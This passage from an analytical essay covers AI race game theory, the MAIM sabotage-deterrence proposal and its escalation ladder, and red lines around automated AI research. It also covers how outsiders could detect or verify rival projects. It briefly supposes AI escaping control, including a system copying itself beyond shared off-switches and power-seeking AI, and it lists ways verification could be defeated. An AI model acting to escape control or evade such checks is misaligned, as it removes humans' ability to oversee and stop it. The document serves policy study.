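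In a simplified example, two equal rivals both race, so each has an even chance of winning, and the winner keeps control 85 per cent of the time. If W = 1, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 0. The race is then worth 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C, or 0.425 − 0.15C, where 0.15C is the expected harm from catastrophe. A guaranteed safe loss is better than the race once C exceeds about 2.8. If W = 0.7, a safe loss is worth 0.3 and the race is worth 0.5525 − 0.15C, so the threshold falls to about 1.7.

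This leaves out something important, because nobody can offer a state a guaranteed safe loss. A state that drops out while its rival races still has to live with the rival's 15 per cent risk. A state that pauses may also win, since pausing in this model means developing slowly with full precautions. The formulas in Roussel and colleagues' appendix take account of both. Putting equal rivals, W = 1 and σ = 0.1 into them gives these payoffs for one state:

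| | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| Outcome | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |

At C = 1 the state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. At C = 10 it does better by pausing, whatever its rival does, which they call Safe Harmony. C = 3 gives the trust dilemma. If the rival is racing, the state loses 0.03 by joining in and 0.19 by standing aside. It would prefer defeat to a race at this point, as the simplified example suggested, if defeat were safe.

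Two thresholds separate these outcomes. A state pauses in reply to a rival that pauses if C is greater than

W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − e^−B) × q − 1,

and it pauses even in reply to a rival that races if C is greater than

sW ÷ (1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

Here, s is the safety level of a racing state (0.85), q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B is (1 − s) ÷ σ, which measures how much speed a state gains by racing. For equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. With W = 0.7, they fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Raising σ to 0.2 instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners helps less when luck matters more.

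The fourth outcome, Subversion, occurs only when the rivals are unequal. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. Once C passes about 1.4, the leader prefers to pause whatever its rival does. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing against a leader that has paused, and it keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it.

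Above 3.6, however, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome, whereas equal rivals do not reach that point until 8.9. This partly supports Aschenbrenner, because a clear leader can be careful, and its caution can make a pause easier to reach. His critics expect the laggard to steal the leader's work or bomb its data centres, and the model allows neither.

### How much weight can the thresholds bear?

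When both states "pause" in Roussel and colleagues' model, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk of losing control, and at W = 1 the other still loses everything. They present their result as a case for a moratorium, but under a real moratorium both states would keep roughly what they have now. That might be worth more than the 0.50 in the table to a country that likes its present position, and less to one that hopes to overtake the leader.

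Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas someone always wins. The threshold for a stable mutual pause also depends on the assumed 15 per cent risk from racing. If the risk were 5 per cent, equal rivals would need C to reach about 2.9 instead of 1.6. They also point out that the states in their model choose only once and that the race ends with the first superintelligence. In reality, the loser might go on to build its own, and the world would run the risk again.

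*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that keep adjusting their speed between a full stop and a full race. If the hazard is low and the firms discount the future enough, they race forever. At intermediate levels of hazard, both racing and slowing down are stable, and at high levels racing no longer is. Faster safety research favours slowing down, but a race is still possible even when safety research almost keeps pace with AI.

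In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), safe development becomes stable only when the risk from unsafe development exceeds about 51 per cent, and it becomes the only stable choice above 92 per cent. Both figures are far higher than Roussel and colleagues' 15 per cent. Much of the difference arises because a player in the game that suffers a disaster gets nothing, which is only slightly worse than developing safely and losing to an unsafe rival.

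In all the models, restraint is stable if the technology is dangerous enough, and either racing or restraint can last over a wide middle range of danger. That range differs between models, mainly because they use different assumptions about how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race.

### Three in a million

The scientists of the Manhattan Project faced a similar choice, because some feared that the first atomic device might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton answered three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that, and the test went ahead. Katzke and Futerman quote Compton as saying, "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The quotation comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, published long after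 the event, so the wording may not be exact.

Roussel and colleagues' 15 per cent is 50,000 times Compton's limit of three in a million. On their scale, someone who refused any risk above that limit, even to turn certain defeat into certain victory, would set C above 300,000. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to stay close to Compton's limit but fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk rather than fall behind a rival. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which would put C at zero or below on Roussel and colleagues' scale.

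The fear of losing control has a precedent in the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy confronted the Soviet Union even though he put the chance of escalation to nuclear war at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers.

Compton's limit would be hard to apply to AI because nobody can yet calculate the risk from superintelligence, as physicists could for the risk of igniting the atmosphere. A government that adopted the limit today could not show that any superintelligence project met it, so it would have to refuse to build superintelligence until somebody worked out how to calculate the risk.

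### Would real governments behave like this?

States act on the risk they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI has been rising since 2023. That year, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risk in the Bletchley Declaration. Several governments then set up AI safety institutes. In later polling, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable.

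These polls and declarations show that people are worried, but C is a ratio that compares catastrophe with victory, and no one was asked to make that comparison. A government could grow more afraid of both losing control and China at the same time, and a higher W raises the level of C at which it would pause. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, accepts that whether the model's conditions hold today "is a separate question".

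Greater fear may also leave states' behavior unchanged for a long time. Suppose C rises from 1 to 3 for both governments. Each now prefers a mutual pause to racing alone, which it did not before, but each will keep racing if it still expects the other to race. In this range, fear makes restraint possible, but the two governments still have to convince each other that they will hold back.

Companies run most of the leading projects, and each weighs catastrophe against its own profits and market position, so its values for W and C may be very different from its government's. There are also more than two companies, and Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually make a race more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and others in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

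An agreement between the United States and China would not by itself end the competition among American companies, though a government can regulate its own companies far more easily than it can bind a foreign state. Some companies might welcome such regulation. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. One would expect such a call from a company that would slow down if it could trust the others to follow.

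Trust between states depends on being able to check each other's compliance. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain when developers keep adjusting their speed, because a firm that cannot see its rival speed up cannot respond. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to know that a country is complying, but not so much that they learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a favourable case for inspection, because a project to build it would need huge data centres that look different from civilian AI and have no role yet in the rest of the economy. This seems too hopeful, since the companies closest to superintelligence also sell AI to the public and can use the same kinds of chips and the same researchers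 for both. Katzke and Futerman concede that checking would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to manage with much less computing power.

They are right, though, that the checks need not be perfect, and Roussel and colleagues' formulas show roughly how good they must be. For equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state should pause only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that its rival will pause too when C = 2, 48 per cent sure when C = 3, and 20 per cent sure when C = 5. The more a government fears losing control, the less proof it needs that the other side has stopped. A government that cannot get even that much proof may look for a way to make its rival's project fail.

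## How is the threat of sabotage meant to stop a rival's project?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to look for ways to sabotage a rival's AI project whether or not any strategist advises it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that bids for AI dominance must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because these states have the motive and the means for sabotage without any treaty. They advise managing the standoff so that fear and guesswork don't lead to war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible strategies, also suggests that a regime of threatened sabotage may be the default.

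### Motive, means and expectation

The motive for sabotage is that a rival's superintelligence would endanger other states whether the rival lost or kept control of it. This reasoning leaves out a rival that keeps control and behaves well. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that no government could count on this. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

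Sabotage is feasible because advanced AI is hard to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the hardware is worth billions of dollars and sits in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that most AI companies have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that if a government did bury its data centres, construction would take three to five times as long as usual and the total cost would rise to hundreds of billions of dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, and a less protected rival might catch up during the longer construction.

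The threat of sabotage deters a state mostly by denial, meaning that the state holds back because it expects its project to fail. As an invented example, suppose a dash for superintelligence costs 10 units and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. If the only alternative is to have no advanced AI, the dash is worth trying unless the chance of sabotage exceeds 90 per cent. If the state could instead gain 30 from ordinary AI that its rivals leave alone, any chance of sabotage above 60 per cent is enough to deter it. The threat may therefore work better when a state has a good alternative, which gives rivals who want to prevent a dash for superintelligence a reason to spare the data centres that run chatbots and drug research.

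A determined government might go ahead despite the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would still be useful, because the government would have to spend some of its research money on defences. It might also choose a less provocative way of developing AI than a recursion. If it fortified its project and refused to negotiate, others would at least know what it intended.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that MAIM can work only if governments already believe in it. A leader who does not know that rivals see a recursion as a mortal threat will not expect them to attack it. This weakens the claim that MAIM already exists, because rivals may have the motive and the means for sabotage without the leader knowing and being deterred.

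### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses from the mildest to the most violent:

1. **Espionage:** Intelligence agencies find out what a rival's project is doing and how far it has got.
2. **Covert sabotage:** Insiders or hackers secretly damage the project so that it fails or disappoints. The precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment programme.
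3. **Overt cyberattack:** The attacker disrupts a data centre or its power supply and accepts that the victim will notice.
4. **Strikes on data centres:** A state physically destroys the site. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is probably unnecessary.
5. **Wider hostilities:** A state threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Sabotage and strikes are forms of denial, because they stop the project itself. Wider hostilities are punishment, and a government would probably turn to them only if it could not reach the project. It would then be risking a general war to prevent something that had not yet happened. The scheme therefore depends heavily on quieter methods such as sabotage working.

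### Keeping the standoff stable

To keep sabotage from leading to a wider conflict, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack on an AI project for the start of a war. They also propose building large data centres far from cities, as nuclear planners did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

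"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that states agree not to fortify their data centres. The model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles. A country that could shoot down a retaliatory attack might be tempted to strike first, and its rival might attack before the defences were ready. Both sides were therefore safer if their cities stayed exposed. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), AI projects would stay exposed for the same reason. Even a rumour that a rival was burying its data centres could persuade a government that it had to sabotage them soon or lose the chance.

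*AI Security Priorities* (2026), by contrast, recommends a national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of American AI, with commitments to respond through measures such as sanctions and diplomatic penalties. If China did the same and both efforts succeeded, neither country could credibly threaten the other's projects, and MAIM would end. The United States can pursue both policies only if it distinguishes between attacks on ordinary AI companies, which it would punish, and attacks on a recursion, which it would have to tolerate. A president seems unlikely to announce that the country would tolerate such attacks.

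The threat of sabotage gives governments some leverage to demand inspections, and inspections make them less likely to attack a harmless site by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could carry out some of these inspections. An AI could examine the code at a data centre and report only whether the project was keeping to its limits, so the other side would learn no trade or military secrets. They call this idea speculative, and both governments would also have to trust the inspecting AI.

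Another proposal is for joint off-switches, which would let states halt a project without bombing it. These might even help after an accident, provided the AI had not copied itself to machines the switches couldn't reach.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the minimal version of MAIM needs no new treaty, while more stable versions include verification and enforcement. This is a significant concession, because governments that had agreed to inspections, unfortified data centres and shared off-switches would already have most of an arms control treaty. MAIM adds an explanation of why suspicious governments might agree to one, which is that each can already damage the other's projects.

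### How the standoff is meant to end

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a system that relies more on verification and less on spying. Governments could then allow a slow recursion, supervised jointly and with little tolerance for risk, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope.

The threat of sabotage can hold back a rival's project only for a limited time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips steadily reduce the hardware an advanced project needs, and that sabotaging a few large sites does little to stop this. Eventually a developer may be able to surpass today's most advanced AI without a large data centre, leaving no obvious target. They conclude that deterrence would probably slow AI progress but not halt it permanently. If so, inspections have to be working before the targets disappear.

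They also doubt that the extra time would be entirely good for safety. Researchers would have longer to learn to align AI, but states in a standoff would want AI that could police and outmanoeuvre their rivals. Training AI to prevail over human opponents may make it more inclined to seek power. States would probably train some AI this way even without MAIM, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether the standoff would raise or lower the overall risk.

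### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, meaning that the victim of an attack can still hit back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a threshold. Suppose a first strike costs I to carry out and has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal. If it fails, the attacker suffers damage D from retaliation. Waiting is worth about zero, since the peace simply continues. The strike is then worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

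(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π.

With I at 10 and D at 1,000, an attacker that is 90 per cent sure of disarming its enemy needs a prize above about 122 to justify attacking. If it is only 10 per cent sure, the prize must exceed 9,100. Submarines and hidden missiles deter attack by keeping π, the chance of disarming the enemy, low.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that waiting, which is fairly safe in a nuclear standoff, could be fatal for the follower in a race to AGI. If the leader controls its AGI, it dominates the follower so completely that the follower cannot retaliate. If the leader loses control of it, the follower is ruined too.

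On these assumptions, states have to act before a rival builds superintelligence, because a threat to retaliate afterwards would be useless. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They reject the objection that states might not retaliate reliably, arguing that a state would disrupt a project because it saw an imminent threat, not because it had been attacked.

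MAIM relies on preemption, so it can succeed even if the threat of sabotage fails to deter a rival, as long as the sabotage stops the rival's AI from recursively improving itself. A nuclear deterrent, by contrast, has failed if anyone has to use it. MAIM could therefore involve a long campaign of repeated attacks rather than a standoff like the nuclear one of the Cold War. Critics doubt that states would carry out such attacks on a nuclear power, or that they could do so without starting a war. Rendall and colleagues, for instance, find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless activity, though they think one might do so in response to an obvious intelligence explosion.

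Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM works even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. A government considering a recursion has to weigh the chance of failure, and it makes little difference to that calculation whether the saboteur would be China, Russia or somebody unknown. This is right, but only if the government knows that sabotage is likely. If an attack is so well hidden that the victim blames a software bug, the victim will fix the bug and try again. Completely secret sabotage can delay a project without deterring another attempt, so some attacks, or at least the general threat of them, must be visible.

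Under both nuclear deterrence and MAIM, a country has less reason to rush if it expects to keep its ability to respond. The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that a country whose retaliatory forces could survive a surprise attack had time to check whether an alarm was real, and that its enemy, knowing this, could be calmer too. Under MAIM, the ability to sabotage has to survive. A government that is confident it could still disable a rival's project in six months can watch and negotiate, while one that expects to lose its access next week may feel that it has to act now.

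### Two fears that need different reassurance

A government that fears domination and a government that fears loss of control both want the same project stopped, but they want different things afterward.

Evidence of a rival's good intentions could reassure a state that fears being dominated with superintelligence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince adversaries that it would never use advanced AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest think Hendrycks and Khoja assume too quickly that such trust is impossible. In their model, State A is about to gain overwhelming power, and State B must decide whether to start a preventive war. War would cause each side a loss of c. If State B waits and State A then overpowers it, State B suffers a larger loss, V. State B should attack only if it thinks the chance of being overpowered is greater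 than c ÷ V. If being overpowered would be five times as bad as war, the threshold is 20 per cent.

State A can lower that chance by accepting a heavy penalty for breaking its promise. If State B is certain that State A will gain overwhelming power and might want to use it, the penalty must be at least as large as all that State A could gain from conquest. Since superintelligence might make that gain enormous, ordinary embarrassment would not be enough. Patell and Guest consider putting American AI chips in another jurisdiction, which could seize them if the United States attacked, and building weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. They admit that these ideas are far from current politics. But a real adversary would be unsure whether superintelligence could bring such power, so a modest promise might keep it below the threshold.

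None of this would reassure a state that fears loss of control, because a government with peaceful intentions can still lose control of its AI, and the AI would not be bound by the government's promises. Better safeguards would reduce this fear, and so would not running the dangerous process at all. The danger is the same whoever runs the process. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even a country's allies would have good reason to be gravely concerned if it began a recursion. By the same logic, the country itself should be just as concerned.

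| Event | A state that fears only domination | A state that fears only loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage sets back a rival's recursion | Reassured while the rival is behind | Reassured until somebody starts another |
| The state begins its own recursion | Reassured | As worried as before |
| A close ally begins a recursion | Mostly reassured | As worried as before |
| A rival proves that its intentions are peaceful | Reassured | No change |
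| A rival makes its recursion much safer | More worried | Reassured |
| Several states supervise a slow recursion | Reassured if they share control | Reassured only if the safeguards are good |

Most governments would fear both domination by a rival and loss of control over AI. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races has a 15 per cent risk of losing control. If the project otherwise brings the rival complete dominance, domination accounts for most of the expected harm unless loss of control would be more than about 5.7 times as bad. A government that thinks the two outcomes are roughly equally bad would therefore be acting mainly on the older, more familiar fear of domination, and would probably continue its own project after sabotaging its rival's.

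That would do little for safety. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. Even if all actors are equally careful, each additional one adds to the danger. If five projects each had an independent 5 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one would escape would be about 23 per cent. Stopping one would reduce this only to about 19 per cent.

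The two fears also lead to different views of MAIM's mutual vulnerability. A state that fears domination wants its rival's projects exposed to sabotage and its own protected, and accepts exposure only as part of a bargain. But a state that fears loss of control has some reason to welcome its own exposure, because a foreign threat may restrain its companies or generals when its own laws do not. The vulnerability therefore has to be mutual for MAIM to work as a safety measure. If only one country could sabotage the other, the threat would protect that country's lead but would not prevent it from starting a recursion of its own.

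### A threat can deter a decision but not an accident

In the 2018 CNAS report, Danzig objects that deterrence does not prevent accidents. Schelling had already answered a similar objection about nuclear war. People in 1960 worried that a meteor on a radar screen or a mad officer might set off a war. He answered that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A false alarm leads to war only if somebody decides to attack, and deterrence can influence that decision even in a panic.

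Schelling's argument is much weaker when applied to AI. In his case, someone must make a decision between the accident and the catastrophe, which leaves a last chance for restraint. In a recursion, the important human decision comes earlier, when somebody starts the process and accepts the risk. The loss of control may then follow without anybody choosing it. A threat has to work before control is lost, because afterwards there may be nobody who could give in to it.

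The threat has the advantage of working even when governments disagree about the danger. A leader who is convinced that the country's AI is safe would not be moved by arguments about safety, but can still be deterred, because rivals will wreck the project anyway. But sabotage doesn't make any project safer. It gives developers a reason to avoid the activities their rivals have noticed, which may not be the most dangerous ones, and a project that rivals tolerate can still go wrong.

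There may also be no single decision to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish a fully autonomous recursion from today's research, in which AI assists people. A company could move from assisted research to a recursion by handing over a few more tasks to AI each month, without ever deciding to start one. Its own government might not notice the change, and a rival would have to detect it from abroad.

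## Could a state see a dangerous project in time?

A government that wants to deter an intelligence recursion has to tell its rival what would provoke a response, and notice if the rival goes ahead anyway. A "red line" is the point at which a state has said or implied that it will respond. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis sets out what deterrence theory requires of a red line. (MIRI is a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence.) A rival must be unable to do the dangerous thing without crossing the line, outsiders must be able to see when it crosses, and both sides must understand where the line is.

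In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear missile launch is unmistakable and that the victim can see it coming in time to react. They doubt that AI research has any comparable moment.

### Fully automated research as a red line

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AIs do fully automated AI research. This choice makes sense because a recursion threatens both domination and loss of control.

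A line drawn at "fully" automated research could miss much of the danger. Suppose AI does part of the research in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual pace. If AI does half of the work, research goes twice as fast. If it does 90 per cent, research goes ten times as fast, which is the speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues assume for a recursion. The project would still not have crossed the line, because people would be doing a tenth of the work. Slow experiments and scarce chips would reduce the real speed-up, but much of the danger could still arrive before full automation. A developer could also pay one employee to approve whatever the AIs proposed, and then truthfully deny that its research was fully automated.

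Abecassis objects that the line comes too late in any case. The AI that a company legitimately uses to write software could also design the company's next model, so permitted use is very close to forbidden use. If a recursion sped up progress tenfold, and a rival took two months to confirm it and another month to interrupt it, the project would already have made two and a half years of progress at the ordinary rate. Abecassis adds that some people expect a recursion to run too fast for anyone to identify it and respond.

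Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* partly supports them. A very fast recursion would take a rival by surprise, but a very slow one might never give the leader a decisive advantage, in which case the rival would have no need to attack. On this view, the threat of attack only has to work for speeds in between. This is less reassuring to a state that fears loss of control than to one that fears domination, because a slow recursion can also escape its developers.

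Handing research over to AI a few tasks at a time is what strategists call "salami slicing", advancing in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Abecassis notes that the same problem complicates deterrence over Ukraine and Taiwan.

States would have more time if they drew the line earlier, at any model that could run a recursion. But training that makes a model better at programming probably makes it better at AI research too, so this line would cover most leading new models, including those built for harmless purposes. Even developers struggle to predict how good their next model will be at a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software. A model can also gain abilities after inspectors have tested it, when its developer trains it further or gives it better tools.

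Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or assembling large numbers of them in data centres. Outsiders can see these activities more easily, but he accepts that such a line would delay some of AI's benefits. It would also need constant revision. If better methods each year halved the number of chips a project needed, a limit of 100,000 chips would have to fall to 12,500 after three years to stop the same project.

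### Can a vague line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Vague laws, such as those that require people to act "reasonably", also restrain people. Delaney gives the example of Russian jets near NATO countries. Nobody has defined exactly what a jet would have to do before NATO shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew intrusions would go unpunished. Governments could make their lines clearer through talks, and an early, minor act of sabotage could show a rival that it had gone too far.

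These examples answer the complaint that nobody has explained the line precisely, but they don't help a government that can't see what its rival is doing. A country notices a blackout and can detect a jet by radar, so it knows when to respond even if its warning was vague. A recursion would be harder to detect because it would take place inside the rival's own computers.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that states threatened with sabotage will agree to inspections, which would solve this problem. Abecassis thinks this argument is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, and needs a convincing threat to get the inspections. The only alternative he sees is to threaten something else, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, and he expects states to resist that as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja propose starting with spying and hacking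 and adding inspections later, which would avoid the circularity if the spying and hacking revealed enough at the start.

### What spies might miss

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that a state could see a dangerous project in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that governments would watch chips, computing power and data centres because these are easy to follow, and would miss advances in algorithms, model design and data efficiency. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and built for much less than American companies were spending. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that it surprised them. The surprise did little harm because R1 did not leap ahead of American models and anyone could study it after its release, but a company secretly using AI to build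 better AI would not publish the result.

The work is also spread across many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American developers of leading models, with others in allied countries. He thinks spying is easier for China, because American companies have poor security, while Chinese companies have close ties to a government with few limits on its counterintelligence. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, so outsiders can learn a good deal about those models, but nothing about the ones the companies keep private.

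Spying can itself raise tensions. An agent who copies files to find out how far a project has got may also be stealing the means to catch up, and the victim cannot tell which was intended. A government that feared sabotage would have good reason to spread false information that made its AI look weaker than it was. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival reaches superintelligence.

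A state could miss a dangerous project or mistake a harmless one for a threat. In Arnold's hypothetical example, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a dash to superintelligence. False alarms would be common even with good intelligence, because most large data centres are harmless. Suppose a country has 20 large data centres, one of which is running a recursion, and a rival's spies judge each site correctly nine times out of ten. On average they would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be wrong.

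A frightened government might attack on weak evidence. Suppose an attack always works and causes a loss of 1 unit, while ignoring a real recursion causes a loss of 10. Attacking then makes sense once the government is 10 per cent confident that the recursion is real. If ignoring it would cause a loss of 100, 1 per cent is enough. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, greater fear of losing control reduced the proof a state needed before it would pause. Here, greater fear also reduces the proof a state needs before it attacks, which could lead to a disastrous mistake.

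Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, and that their proposals for talks and inspections would reduce it. They are right that states would be no better informed without those proposals. But deterrence works only if people who might start a dangerous project expect someone to notice, and Hendrycks and Khoja give no reason to think anyone would.

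### What could an outsider learn in 2026?

Some of the most useful information was public. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, announced an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI labour for every human workday. At that ratio, a company with a thousand researchers would have the equivalent of 3,100 agents working eight-hour days, so a state could no longer identify an unusual project by its use of thousands of AIs.

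Agents were still some way from working autonomously. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. People also still set the priorities. By November, agents were completing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Success varied widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents failed 75 per cent of the time at complex code for inference (running a finished model). OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, so a high average success rate would not show that recursive self-improvement was close.

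Google DeepMind's statements are harder to interpret. In October the company reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Late in November one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have meant only that AI now helps to build its successors, which is true of every leading developer and falls well short of recursive self-improvement. A nervous analyst in Beijing could take the two statements as evidence of a sudden breakthrough, or as proof that the first one was false.

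Anthropic gave outsiders much better access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's score on an index of AI capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to combine it.

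Anthropic had set its own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its report, and METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. If people with this much access cannot agree on whether a company has crossed its own threshold, a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to be able to tell.

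Still, a spy service would not need a precise figure. A method that cannot tell a 1.5-fold speedup in research from a 2.8-fold one could probably tell a twofold speedup from a tenfold one. But by the time research was going ten times as fast, little time might remain to act.

Someone who looked only at released models might have missed the acceleration in AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models could be read as showing one jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but that the faster trend becomes clear once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A rival government would most want to know about those unreleased models.

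Measurements of AI capabilities may also become less reliable as those capabilities become more important. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Success at coding is easy to check automatically, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Research judgement of this kind is among the last things keeping people in charge of research, so it is the ability a foreign government would most need to detect, but the tests for it are the least reliable.

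The best warning would probably come from a company's own usage records. OpenAI sorts its agents' output by stage of research, and in August high-level planning was still a minimal share of it. A sharp rise in that share would be a stronger sign of approaching recursive self-improvement than a new data centre. A foreign intelligence service could try to steal such records, or read them if companies had to publish them. OpenAI wants companies to be required to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly, which would inform Beijing as well as American voters. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". The evidence that would best reassure a rival may therefore also help it catch up.

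### Ways of checking

Verification could let governments rely less on spies and press statements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys methods that might work between two governments willing to put their full resources into cheating. The table lists the main methods and the paper's estimates of how ready each was.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | What would defeat it |
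|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centres are, and roughly how big | Available | Hidden sites, or many small ones working together |
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a declared site has, and whether any leave | Could begin at once if the host agreed | Chips that nobody declared |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Needs more secure chips | Stealing the secret key a chip uses to identify itself |
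| Power readings from chips | Possibly what kind of work they are doing | Difficult against a determined state | Making one kind of work resemble another |
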